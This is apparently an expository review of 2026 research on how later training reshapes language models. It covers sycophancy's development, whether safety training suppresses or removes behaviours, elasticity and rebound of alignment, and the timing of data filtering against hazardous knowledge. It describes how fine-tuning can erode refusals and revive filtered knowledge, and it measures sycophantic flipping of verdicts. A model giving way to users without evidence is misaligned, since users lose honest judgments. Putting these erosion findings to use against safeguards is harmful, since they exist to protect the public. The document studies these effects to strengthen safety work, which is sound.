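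Chance overlap is a bigger problem in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026). The paper identifies the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter model used for chemistry questions, and reports that 52% of these remained in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after further reinforcement learning. But the original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads, and the new ones contained 265 and 296. Random sets of those sizes would include, on average, 46% and 51% of the original heads. The overlap after supervised fine-tuning is therefore barely above chance. Either fine-tuning replaced most of the circuit, or the method doesn't find the same heads reliably. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would help show which.

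Even the last part of base-model training can reorganise a circuit. Li and Subramani found that the components OLMo-2-1B consistently used for the John-and-Mary task had a necessity of 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main pretraining stage. After the short final annealing stage, which is this model's midtraining, their necessity was only 9 to 13%. The model's accuracy on the task also changed during training, so this is not clear evidence that a circuit can change while behaviour stays the same.

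### Which questions make a model give way

Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who offers no new evidence, is the clearest example of a safety-relevant trait that takes shape late. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured it at 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, including OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3.

In each trial, the model reads a short moral account, such as one by somebody who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The neutral remark is necessary because models also change their verdict without pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B did so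 46% of the time. The amount of sycophancy is therefore

amount = flip probability after opposing opinion − flip probability after neutral remark

averaged over 240 accounts and both planted verdicts.

In most lineages, sycophancy was present before post-training, but it appeared at different times. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon was already sycophantic at its first public checkpoint. In Apertus, sycophancy stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy seems to change with the training data, but developers usually changed other things at the same time, so Huang and Cai could not isolate the cause.

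Two models can have the same average and still give way on different accounts. Huang and Cai therefore also made an item map for each checkpoint, with one number per account:

M = log-odds of a flip after opposing opinion − log-odds of a flip after neutral remark

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Using log-odds makes accounts with different starting points comparable. A rise in flip probability from 50% to 73% and one from 95% to 98% both count as about 1, although the second is much smaller in percentage points. M was averaged over both planted verdicts, two wordings of the opinion and two orders of the answer options.

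Hermes-3 and Meta's instruction-tuned model both came from the same Llama base. For the peanut account, the opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, a rise of about 4.7 in log-odds, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model, a rise of about 0.4.

To find out when the final map forms, one could simply correlate each checkpoint's map with that of the finished model. But the maps might agree only because both models are unsure about the same accounts. Huang and Cai therefore first predicted the final map from the checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the checkpoint's own map and measured how far the error fell on accounts they had not used to fit the prediction:

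I = 1 − (error with map / error without map)

If the error falls from 100 to 85, I is 0.15. It never exceeded 0.15 during pretraining in OLMo-3 7B, K2-Horizon or Apertus. A value of 0.15 does not mean that 15% of the accounts matched.

The table gives I for two finished versions of OLMo-3 7B, one for chat and one for reasoning. The figures cover 13 different user remarks, including bare challenges such as "Are you sure?".

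| Checkpoint used to predict the final map | Chat version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Best finished model from another route | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Own supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Own preference training | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Post-training therefore largely determined which accounts would make these models give way. In SmolLM3, the map also took shape in the last stages. The exception was five versions of OLMo-3 7B that developers trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, for which the base model's map gave values of 0.33 to 0.94, or 0.05 to 0.76 with chat formatting. Reinforcement learning alone thus seems to preserve more of the base model's map than other kinds of post-training do.

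This is strong evidence that pretraining does not fix such a trait in detail. It is weaker evidence that later training can overwrite a settled structure, because most lineages had no settled map. Even neighbouring pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 predicted little of each other's maps, with median values of I between 0.01 and 0.13. In K2-Horizon, however, later training did replace an established pattern. Its map was fairly stable during midtraining, with median I of 0.60 and 0.43 in two model sizes, yet it predicted little of the final map.

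The study measures behaviour, so it doesn't identify the components responsible. Its results are compatible with the finding that the heads for following hints exist before post-training. The same heads could operate in every version of a model, while post-training determines which questions activate them. The base model's activations contained some further information about the final map, but using them reduced the remaining error by only 7 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models and 17 to 18 for the 32-billion ones.

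The base model is therefore a poor guide for someone auditing a finished model for weak points. Huang and Cai used earlier or related models to pick out the fifth of accounts most likely to make the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 give way. The checkpoint from after Tülu 3's own preference training correctly identified 90% of them, while a related model from the same base identified 50%.

### Which structures later training has reached

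Later training has changed where middle layers attend, how strongly late layers represent formatting, which connections a task depends on, and which questions trigger sycophancy. The strongest evidence that it leaves structures alone comes from the heads that follow hints and the direction that favours the prompt over memory. But that training didn't require those structures to change, because strengthening them or using them more often was enough to reduce the loss. Their survival is therefore no evidence that training could not have changed them.

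*Circuit Condensation* (2026) is more informative because its training targeted the circuit directly. The method adjusts a model's weights so that fewer connections can carry out a task. The same search with frozen weights produced larger circuits in 29 of 32 comparisons, by an average factor of 7.4. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which did not aim to shrink the circuits, still roughly halved their size. So later training can substantially reorganise how a model performs a task it already knows, and it does so far more when the objective targets the circuit.

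None of these experiments ran this kind of test on the structures with the earliest known formation dates, such as induction heads or the agreement circuit. To test premise 3 fairly, researchers would fine-tune a finished model on an objective it can meet only by changing what an induction head does, while also training it to keep its other abilities. They could then restore the head's old weights to check that the change was in the head and not in the layers around it.

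## Whether old behaviour is removed or only suppressed

A model that has stopped doing something after further training may still be close to doing it again. Researchers can check by training it on the old behaviour and counting the steps until the behaviour returns. A suppressed ability is still in the weights and returns with little training, whereas a model has to learn a removed one again. To tell which has happened, they need a second model that never had the ability but is otherwise the same. They can then calculate

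savings = 1 − (steps to regain the behaviour / steps the second model needs to learn it)

To tell whether safety training removed a behaviour or only suppressed it, we can compare how quickly the model relearns it with how quickly a model that never had it does. Suppose safety training stops a model from insulting users, and 100 steps of training on insults bring the behaviour back. If a second model that never insulted anyone needs 1,000 steps to learn it, the first model relearned it in 90% fewer steps, so safety training mostly suppressed the behaviour. If the second model needs 110 steps, the first relearned it in only 9% fewer, so safety training removed nearly all of it.

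### The model that never had the behaviour

A test for a suppressed skill should compare how fast a model relearns it with how fast a similarly trained model learns it for the first time, rather than with an untrained network. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models with every reply to check excluded from the loss, then included those replies. The models learned the skill with under 8% of the tokens that an untrained network needed, because they had already learned a lot about chess. Compared with an untrained network, they would have seemed to be recovering a suppressed skill. Chess models that had learned the skill and lost it needed only 5 to 20% as many tokens as chess models that had never trained on it, starting from the same score.

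Savings can also be negative. *UNO* (2025) reports a relearning test on image generators that had unlearned one class of picture. With handwritten digits, every generator recovered less of the class than a model retrained without that class. With faces, every generator recovered more than the retrained model.

A model can score well straight after safety training whether its old behaviour was removed or only suppressed, so good scores can't show which happened. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested this on two small language models, using facts known in advance to be either still stored or never learned. Some copies learned the birth cities of 108 invented people, then unlearned 48 of them with the lower layers frozen, so those layers still encoded the cities exactly as before. Other copies never trained on those 48.

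For each measure, Kaleem calculated the chance that a randomly chosen person would score higher in an unlearned model than in a never-taught one. A value of 0.5 means that the measure doesn't distinguish the models. Accuracy gave 0.51 to 0.58, and the relearning test gave 0.65 to 0.80. In the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the 48 people and measured how much it improved on the other half. The cities were arbitrary, so one half contained no information about the other, and a never-taught model had no earlier knowledge of them to recover.

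Classifiers that read the cities from the activations also separated these models, but their results differed from the relearning results when Kaleem tried established unlearning methods. After one method, the classifiers scored 0.50 to 0.54, as if the cities were gone, while relearning scored 0.82. An ability can therefore return quickly even when classifiers can't detect it in the activations. However, Kaleem had only one never-taught model for the relearning comparison.

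The unlearned models also gave the correct city a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. Lacking information about a person would not lower the probability of the correct city in particular, so an unusually low probability is a sign of suppression. Part of the drop was general damage, since it also occurred for people whom none of the models had been taught about.

A proper comparison for a large language model could require repeating pretraining without the relevant data, which few researchers can afford. Much of the evidence on safety training therefore relies on weaker comparisons.

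### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining, which they call elasticity. Their argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a compression program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. This is the model's loss on that token, measured in bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

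Suppose a model of limited size has to compress its pretraining data and its safety data together, and the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large. Spending one more bit on every safety token then costs no more than spending a thousandth of a bit more on every pretraining token. If a third data set starts to compete for the model's capacity, the cheapest response is to give up accuracy on the safety data. Ji and colleagues derive the rule that

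size of data set × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every data set

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. In the example, the fit to the safety data would change 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation has two weaknesses. It treats the model as if it had trained on all the data sets together, so the order of training plays no part. Safety data would be equally fragile in the first batch of pretraining and in the last batch of fine-tuning. The sign also seems to be wrong. Ji and colleagues define the rate in their theorem as a constant minus the code length, so the rise they derive should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse. The case for elasticity therefore rests mainly on their experiments, which test two predictions:

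- **Resistance.** A pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so training it away from that distribution is harder than training it back.
- **Rebound.** The further fine-tuning has moved a model, the faster it returns when the training is reversed.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on three data sets. They saved a checkpoint after each third of the data and collected its answers to new prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Loss was lower when later checkpoints were trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the answers differed between the two directions, so the result may only mean that earlier checkpoints write more predictable text.

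Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models given more first-stage examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models given fewer. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to resistance near the pretraining distribution. With film reviews, the pattern also appeared when they trained on negative reviews first, and when they used preference training for the second stage.

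A pull towards pretraining could explain why the better models fell faster, but it doesn't obviously explain why they ended up lower. A pull towards a common starting point should bring all the models to about the same level.

Rebound increased with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards, and a 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded. Rebound also increased with the amount of pretraining in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If both trends continue, safety fine-tuning will become less durable as developers train larger models on more data.

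Both trends have other possible explanations. Larger models often learn more from the same number of examples, so they may have picked up the opposite behaviour faster. After longer pretraining, a change of fixed size also does more damage, an effect called progressive sensitivity. This would make fine-tuned behaviour easier to disrupt, even without a pull in any particular direction. Training each base model directly on the opposite data would show how fast it learns that behaviour when there is no earlier fine-tuning to reverse.

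There is some evidence that the choice of fine-tuning examples affects how close a safety-trained model ends up to its pretrained version. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two assistant models on harmless instructions, comparing the examples that produced the largest gradients with examples that produced medium ones. The large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions, and further from their safety-trained ones, than the medium-gradient examples did. In Llama, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 with large gradients and 0.68 with medium ones. In Qwen, it was 0.14 and 0.18.

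But the large-gradient examples tended to be tasks with short answers, whereas an assistant model would normally respond at length. The models may have moved towards their pretrained versions because the examples called for a less assistant-like style, not because of any lasting tendency to return to them.

### The imprint of earlier fine-tuning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to the amount of pretraining data. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, such as a safe one. In the simplest case, every answer is a single token, and training on one token doesn't directly affect the scores of the others. One step of fine-tuning then changes S by approximately

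learning rate × S × (1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

rebound = (1 − S) × N⁻ − S × N⁺

The drive measures how much better the training data match the model's aligned answers than its other answers. N⁺ measures how concentrated the model's aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model always gives the same one and 0.1 if it is equally likely to give any of ten. N⁻ is the same measure for the other answers.

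Suppose S is 0.9 and N⁻ is 0.1. The rebound is −0.89 if the model always refuses in the same words, but −0.08 if it has ten equally likely refusals. The rebound cannot move a model by itself, because the drive exactly cancels it when the training data match the model's current answers. But data unrelated to safety provide little drive, so the rebound can lower S when the model trains on them.

Huang and colleagues could not measure these quantities in large models, but they tested the prediction about narrowness. They trained models on different sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed refusal to replies in ten styles. At the same level of safety, the models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only harmless instructions.

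They then examined what remains after such a reversal. They first fine-tuned models on one kind of data for up to 1,024 steps, then trained them on the opposite kind until the behaviour score returned to its original level, to within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews. Finally, they measured the log-probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to each token of the data used first. The table shows the average over three runs, with the base model for comparison.

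| First-stage data | Base model | After 128 first-stage steps, then reversal | After 1,024 first-stage steps, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| Positive film reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.86 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Harmful advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.14 |

All the reversed models still gave their first-stage data more probability than the base model did. For safe replies, the largest difference amounts to about 40% higher probability per token. In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the models on the first-stage data again, and those with a longer first stage changed faster. This was true of harmful behaviour as well as safe behaviour, so a model that developers have corrected may remain unusually easy to make harmful again.

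A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain these differences by itself, because the models compared had the same pretraining and nearly the same behaviour score. They differed in how long the first stage had lasted. Huang and colleagues consider the result compatible with elasticity, but explaining it also requires what they call an imprint.

The imprint is probably smaller than the comparison with the base model suggests. Negative film reviews also teach a model how people write film reviews, so the second stage may have made positive reviews more probable too. In both film-review experiments, over 80% of the rise was already present after the shortest first stage. The experiments lacked a model that had only the second stage, which would have tested this. The effect of a longer first stage is better evidence of an imprint. It is clearest for safe replies, although models with a longer first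 stage may also have needed more second-stage training to return to their original score.

### Traces of a forgotten first language

*Lost but not erased* includes the comparison that the safety experiments lacked. The researchers trained speech models with 109 million parameters to transcribe one language, then switched them abruptly to another, using about 1,000 hours of speech each in English, French and German. To test for traces of German, they compared models switched from German to French with models trained only on French and models switched from English to French. The comparison with the English-to-French models shows whether an advantage comes from German itself or from having learned any earlier language.

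Training switched from German to French after at most 8,400 updates, during a 12,000-update warm-up. The learning rate did not decay afterwards, so small late updates could not have preserved the models' German. Within 4,000 updates of French, their accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, hardly better than the 25.4% they scored when given shuffled data instead of speech. Their final accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French.

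When training returned to German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models (95% confidence interval 12.3 to 16.2%). They needed 12.8% fewer steps than the models that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from German specifically. By the savings measure, French training had removed most, but not all, of what the models knew of German.

The trace was mainly in the first four of the 12 layers that process the sound. Swapping these layers with those of a French-only model reduced the relearning advantage more than swapping later layers did. On average, the traces in the activations were strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 training updates on the first language and slightly weaker after 8,400, so more German at the start did not always leave a larger trace.

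### Why suppression comes before removal

Early and late training both leave traces that further training does not remove. The speech models learned German at the very start of training, and the safe replies came long after pretraining, but some of each survived training on something else. A lasting trace is therefore not evidence that early training has a special status. Researchers have not measured the two kinds of trace on the same scale, so these results don't show which is stronger.

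Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why traces could survive in either case in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable forms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of those forms. This is like teaching a model that "big" and "large" mean the same, then training it on text that uses only "large". The models soon produced almost none of the missing forms, but they still understood them in a prompt and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

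The new text gives the model a consistent reason to stop writing "big". Each step moves the weights in much the same direction, so the distance grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. Nothing in the text pushes the model to misunderstand "big", so that ability decays only as noise moves the weights about, and the distance then grows with the square root of the number of steps. This gives

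steps until suppression ∝ 1 / learning rate

steps until the representation decays ∝ 1 / learning rate²

Lowering the learning rate tenfold therefore makes suppression ten times slower and decay a hundred times slower, so brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate is likely to suppress a behaviour without removing it. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation when they fine-tuned a bilingual transformer on one of its two languages.

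The old representations did eventually change, which counts against the strict form of premise 3, that later training cannot change a settled structure. Weight decay made the change happen sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. The new text in these experiments only left the old forms out, so training that deliberately targets a structure might change it much sooner. But a changed representation does not prove that the old behaviour was removed. In Kaleem's experiments, models quickly relearned facts that classifiers could no longer detect in the models' activations.

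## When data filtering has to begin

A suppressed ability can return because the model still has it. Data filtering removes text before the model trains on it, so that the ability never forms. According to the argument for acting early, filtering must begin before the relevant structures settle. There is good evidence that filtering from the first step works, but much less evidence about filtering that starts late. A late filter also lets through more of the unwanted text, so it is hard to tell whether the results come from the timing or from the extra text.

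### Filtering from the first step

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected data. Their filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. If a document contains two or more of them, a small classifier decides whether to remove it. Over 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to training compute. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

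The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to hazardous ones. Many are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%, where chance is 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder version, the researchers didn't present the options together, but compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, which is about chance. Filtering lowered the score on a broad test of general knowledge only slightly, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

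To test how durable the filtered models' ignorance was, the researchers trained the finished models on text about the filtered subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The main safeguard tested was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on hazardous text. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but soon failed when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information if it was in the prompt, and the test's 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of what the models had already trained on.

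None of this tests starting the filter late. O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of the strict and lenient filters in pretraining and midtraining, so every filtered model had a filter in both stages. The average score on the two hazardous-knowledge tests was between 29.9% and 31.0% for every combination, compared with 39.7% without filtering. The team also published the unfiltered model from the end of pretraining, so other researchers could continue training it on filtered midtraining data. The filter would then begin 91% of the way through training.

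### Starting the filter late

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did delay the filter. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier labels single tokens, because medical content is often scattered through other text. An article on hydroponic farming might mention salmonella in one sentence, for example. Conversely, only about half of the tokens were medical in the documents that a document-level classifier would have removed. They filtered the medical tokens in two ways:

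- **Masking** leaves the tokens in the text, but the model gets no training in predicting them.
- **Removal** also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model cannot read them either.

To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with removal, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the compute that the filtered model used. Filtering whole documents instead had a smaller effect, with an unfiltered model needing about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

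In the timing experiment, Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 521 million parameters and varied when masking began. Masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective, by the same compute measure, than masking from the start. They describe filtering only towards the end of training as exponentially worse than filtering throughout.

This is the most direct evidence on when filtering has to begin, and it is a good reason not to wait until 40% of the way through pretraining. It doesn't establish a critical period for medical knowledge, because the models also differ in how much medical text they trained on. A model with a delayed filter has trained on 40% of it, while a model with a filter from the start has trained on almost none.

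This difference in amount could explain a large effect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose filtering starts 40% of the way through training and the model keeps exactly what it has learned about medicine by then. It will predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/2.5 of the compute. If filtering from the start would have left it matching a model trained with 1/25 of the compute, the delay has made filtering ten times less effective, even though the medical text would have taught the model just as much at any other time.

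A further complication is that the learning rate in these runs rose during the first 10% of training and then fell along a cosine to a tenth of its peak. The first 40% of the steps therefore accounted for about 60% of the learning rate summed over training, so the medical text that got through came when each step moved the weights furthest.

### Separating timing from amount

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model on 10 billion tokens, of which 2%, or 200 million, are harmful and evenly distributed. Once filtering starts, it removes all the harmful tokens and nothing else, and harmless text replaces them. The learning rate falls from its peak to zero on a cosine schedule.

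| Filter starts at | Harmful tokens seen | Harmless tokens after that | Share of total learning rate already used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 billion | 0% |
| 20% | 40 million | 8 billion | 39% |
| 60% | 120 million | 4 billion | 90% |

Now suppose that the model learns one harmful fact from every 1,000 harmful tokens, at any point in training, and never forgets any. The three models end up with 0, 40,000 and 120,000 harmful facts. In this example, the models with later filters learn more harmful facts only because they see more harmful text. In a real run, the model whose filter starts last has also had the least time to forget, and it saw almost all of its harmful text before the learning rate became small.

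By the same arithmetic, missing the beginning of training may not matter much. A perfect filter that started 2% of the way through training, about when Pythia models have learned subject-verb agreement, would let through 4 million harmful tokens. So would a filter that ran from the first step and missed 2% of the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in their test set. If only the amount of harmful text matters, a developer gains as much by catching that missed 2% as by filtering the first 2% of training. If training has an early critical period, the two errors are not equivalent, but nobody seems to have compared them.

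The simplest way to separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount is to compare the delayed filter, which leaves only the first 20% of the run unfiltered, with a filter that leaves only the last 20% unfiltered. Both models would train on 40 million harmful tokens, but the second would probably do better on harmful questions just because it trained on the answers more recently.

A better experiment would hold the learning rate constant and let the harmful text through in one of three windows: the first 20% of training, the next 20%, or the 20% after that. Some models would get 40 million harmful tokens, others 120 million, and a control model none. Because the windows close at different times, researchers would test each model twice, once 4 billion tokens after its window closed and again at the end of the run. The first test gives the effects of the harmful text the same time to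 fade in every model, and the second compares models after the same total training. Both tests would measure the model's knowledge and how much further training it needs to catch up with an unfiltered model.

If only the amount matters, the window will make no difference. If the first window leaves the most knowledge in both tests, even though those models have had the longest to forget, there is a critical period and filtering should begin at the start of training. Token masking would suit this experiment well, since every model could train on the same text and differ only in which harmful tokens it learned to predict.

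The closest existing experiment suggests the opposite. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M on a fixed amount of text for a target task, such as classifying news articles, and varied when this text appeared during a longer run of other training. The later the text appeared, the less retraining the model tended to need to recover the task.

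They explain this with a model that has a single weight. One harmful example moves the weight by η, the learning rate, and each later step on harmless data shrinks that effect by the same proportion:

remaining effect = η × (1 − η)ⁿ

where n is the number of later steps. With η = 0.01, about 37% of the original effect remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. If pretraining works like this, a developer who can filter only part of a run should filter the end, which is the opposite of acting early. But the experiment used a small model and simple tasks, and it compared recent training with older training, so it may show only that models forget.

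### Methods that use the harmful text

Two other methods keep the harmful text and use it during training, so researchers can vary when an intervention starts without changing how much harmful text the model learns from in the ordinary way.

The first is selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) because filters make mistakes. It reserves a small part of the network, such as one attention head in 32 and a few neurons in each layer, for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as harmful, only the reserved part changes. The reserved part is switched off for some of the harmless text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled harmful text also tends to change mainly the reserved part, so this method has an advantage over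 a filter that misses some documents.

Shilov and colleagues tested the method by trying to remove biology from what a 254-million-parameter model learned from Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered data and 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology after pretraining. The whole data set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered models had to learn the subject from a large part of the original text, as one would expect if the knowledge had never formed.

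In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models of the same size on the same articles, switching gradient masking on after 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of training, or not at all. They then measured how well the activations for biology articles separated from those for other subjects. Separation changed most between starting at 40% and starting at 60%. When they applied a standard unlearning method, the models that had started by 40% lost about a quarter as much general performance as the unmasked model for the same amount of forgetting. A second method gave a similar result, but a third gave a much smaller benefit.

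Starting at 40% was therefore early enough to get much of the benefit, which is evidence against a deadline in the first few per cent of the run. However, these researchers used masking only to separate the subjects and never removed the reserved part, so the result may not apply to removal. The models that started masking earlier also had more masked steps. Training a model with masking only in the first 60% of the run would help show whether the starting point matters or just the number of masked steps.

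The other method adds suppression to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the documents that their classifier rated most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical quarter of the removed text, updating the weights to raise the loss. The model thus learns to predict medical text badly while it learns everything else.

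With filtering alone, a model with about 1 billion parameters had to train on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. With suppression, it took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. When unlearning was applied to the filtered model after pretraining, it took only 0.15 million.

These numbers are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, even for filtering alone. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of medical papers. Those predictions can improve quickly as a model picks up the papers' vocabulary and style. So a claim that a filtered model withstands a certain amount of training means little unless we know which test was used.

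Glarou and Jaggi also compared starting points for suppression. They kept the number of suppression steps the same and adjusted the strength of suppression so that the models did about equally well on general text. The table shows how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering alone.

| Parameters | Suppression from 0% | From 20% | From 60% |
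|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | – | 16.0 |

Starting suppression at 60% gave the most resistance at every model size. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford, because the filter still ran from the beginning and only the suppression started late. In the largest of these models, however, early suppression did less damage to biology. The loss on biology questions rose by 0.70 when suppression started at 0% and by 1.02 when it started at 60%. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a small model needs more training than a larger one before medicine is distinct enough from other subjects to suppress separately. They pretrained only one model for each setting, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

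The best time to start an intervention therefore depends on what it does. Delaying a filter has no benefit, since the model learns something from harmful text whenever it gets through. Suppression, however, can be started too early, because it works on representations that the model has already begun to form.

### What a complete filter leaves open

Even if a filter works perfectly from the first step, how easily the model learns the filtered subject later also depends on what else it has learned. A model that knows a lot of general biology will probably learn about a particular virus faster than one that knows none, even if neither has read about the virus before. Similarly, general chess training helped models learn replies to check.

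Rosati and colleagues prove more generally that two models can contain equally little information about the removed text and still learn it at very different speeds, because the speed also depends on how their weights respond to training. In short tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, depending on how the weights represented the same function. These tests lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000, but they do show that slow relearning in one test doesn't guarantee slow relearning in others.

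Filters also remove text that developers want to keep. In one test by O'Brien and colleagues, 56% of the documents that their list of terms flagged were not hazardous. Removing such documents could leave fewer examples of rules that a model should learn, and the model might then lose those rules, as in natural ungrokking. Filtering had mixed effects on one safety behaviour, refusal, when Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

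Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made safety-trained models easier to manipulate. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise even after filtering. If so, even the best results on filtering hazardous knowledge are little help in deciding when, or whether, to filter for such traits.

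Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) raise a possible objection to all filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after many passes through the data. They estimate that training on the full archive would give a lower loss than training on data from one widely used filter only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 30 million times the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* training run.

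But those filters select for quality, to make the model better at predicting text in general, while a safety filter is meant to keep the model bad at one subject. When unfiltered data gives better results in these experiments, it is because the model has learned something from text that the filters would have discarded, which is what a safety filter is supposed to prevent.

The result does make safety filtering look harder, though. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models benefited even from documents whose words were in random order. Such models may also learn from the few harmful documents, or fragments, that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but that a small increase in labelling errors weakened it considerably. They warn that the trend with size could reverse in much larger models. For those models, the filter's accuracy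 could matter more than whether filtering started at the first training step or slightly later.

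## When safety data should enter training

Developers can also make a model safer by training it on text such as refusals of dangerous requests, explanations of why something is harmful, or stories in which an AI system behaves well. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about when this training should start. Sam and colleagues mostly got the safest models by waiting until pretraining was 20 to 60% complete. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues found that adding text at the very end worked nearly as well as adding about ten times as much throughout. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues found that a model keeps a skill better if pretraining included some of the relevant data.

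The researchers disagree partly because they tested their models at different times. Suppose one model refuses 95% of dangerous requests when its developer releases it, and 60% after a customer fine-tunes it to process invoices. Another refuses 90% at first and 85% after the same fine-tuning. The first model behaves better at release, but the second model's safety training is more durable.

### Starting safety data at 0, 20 or 60%

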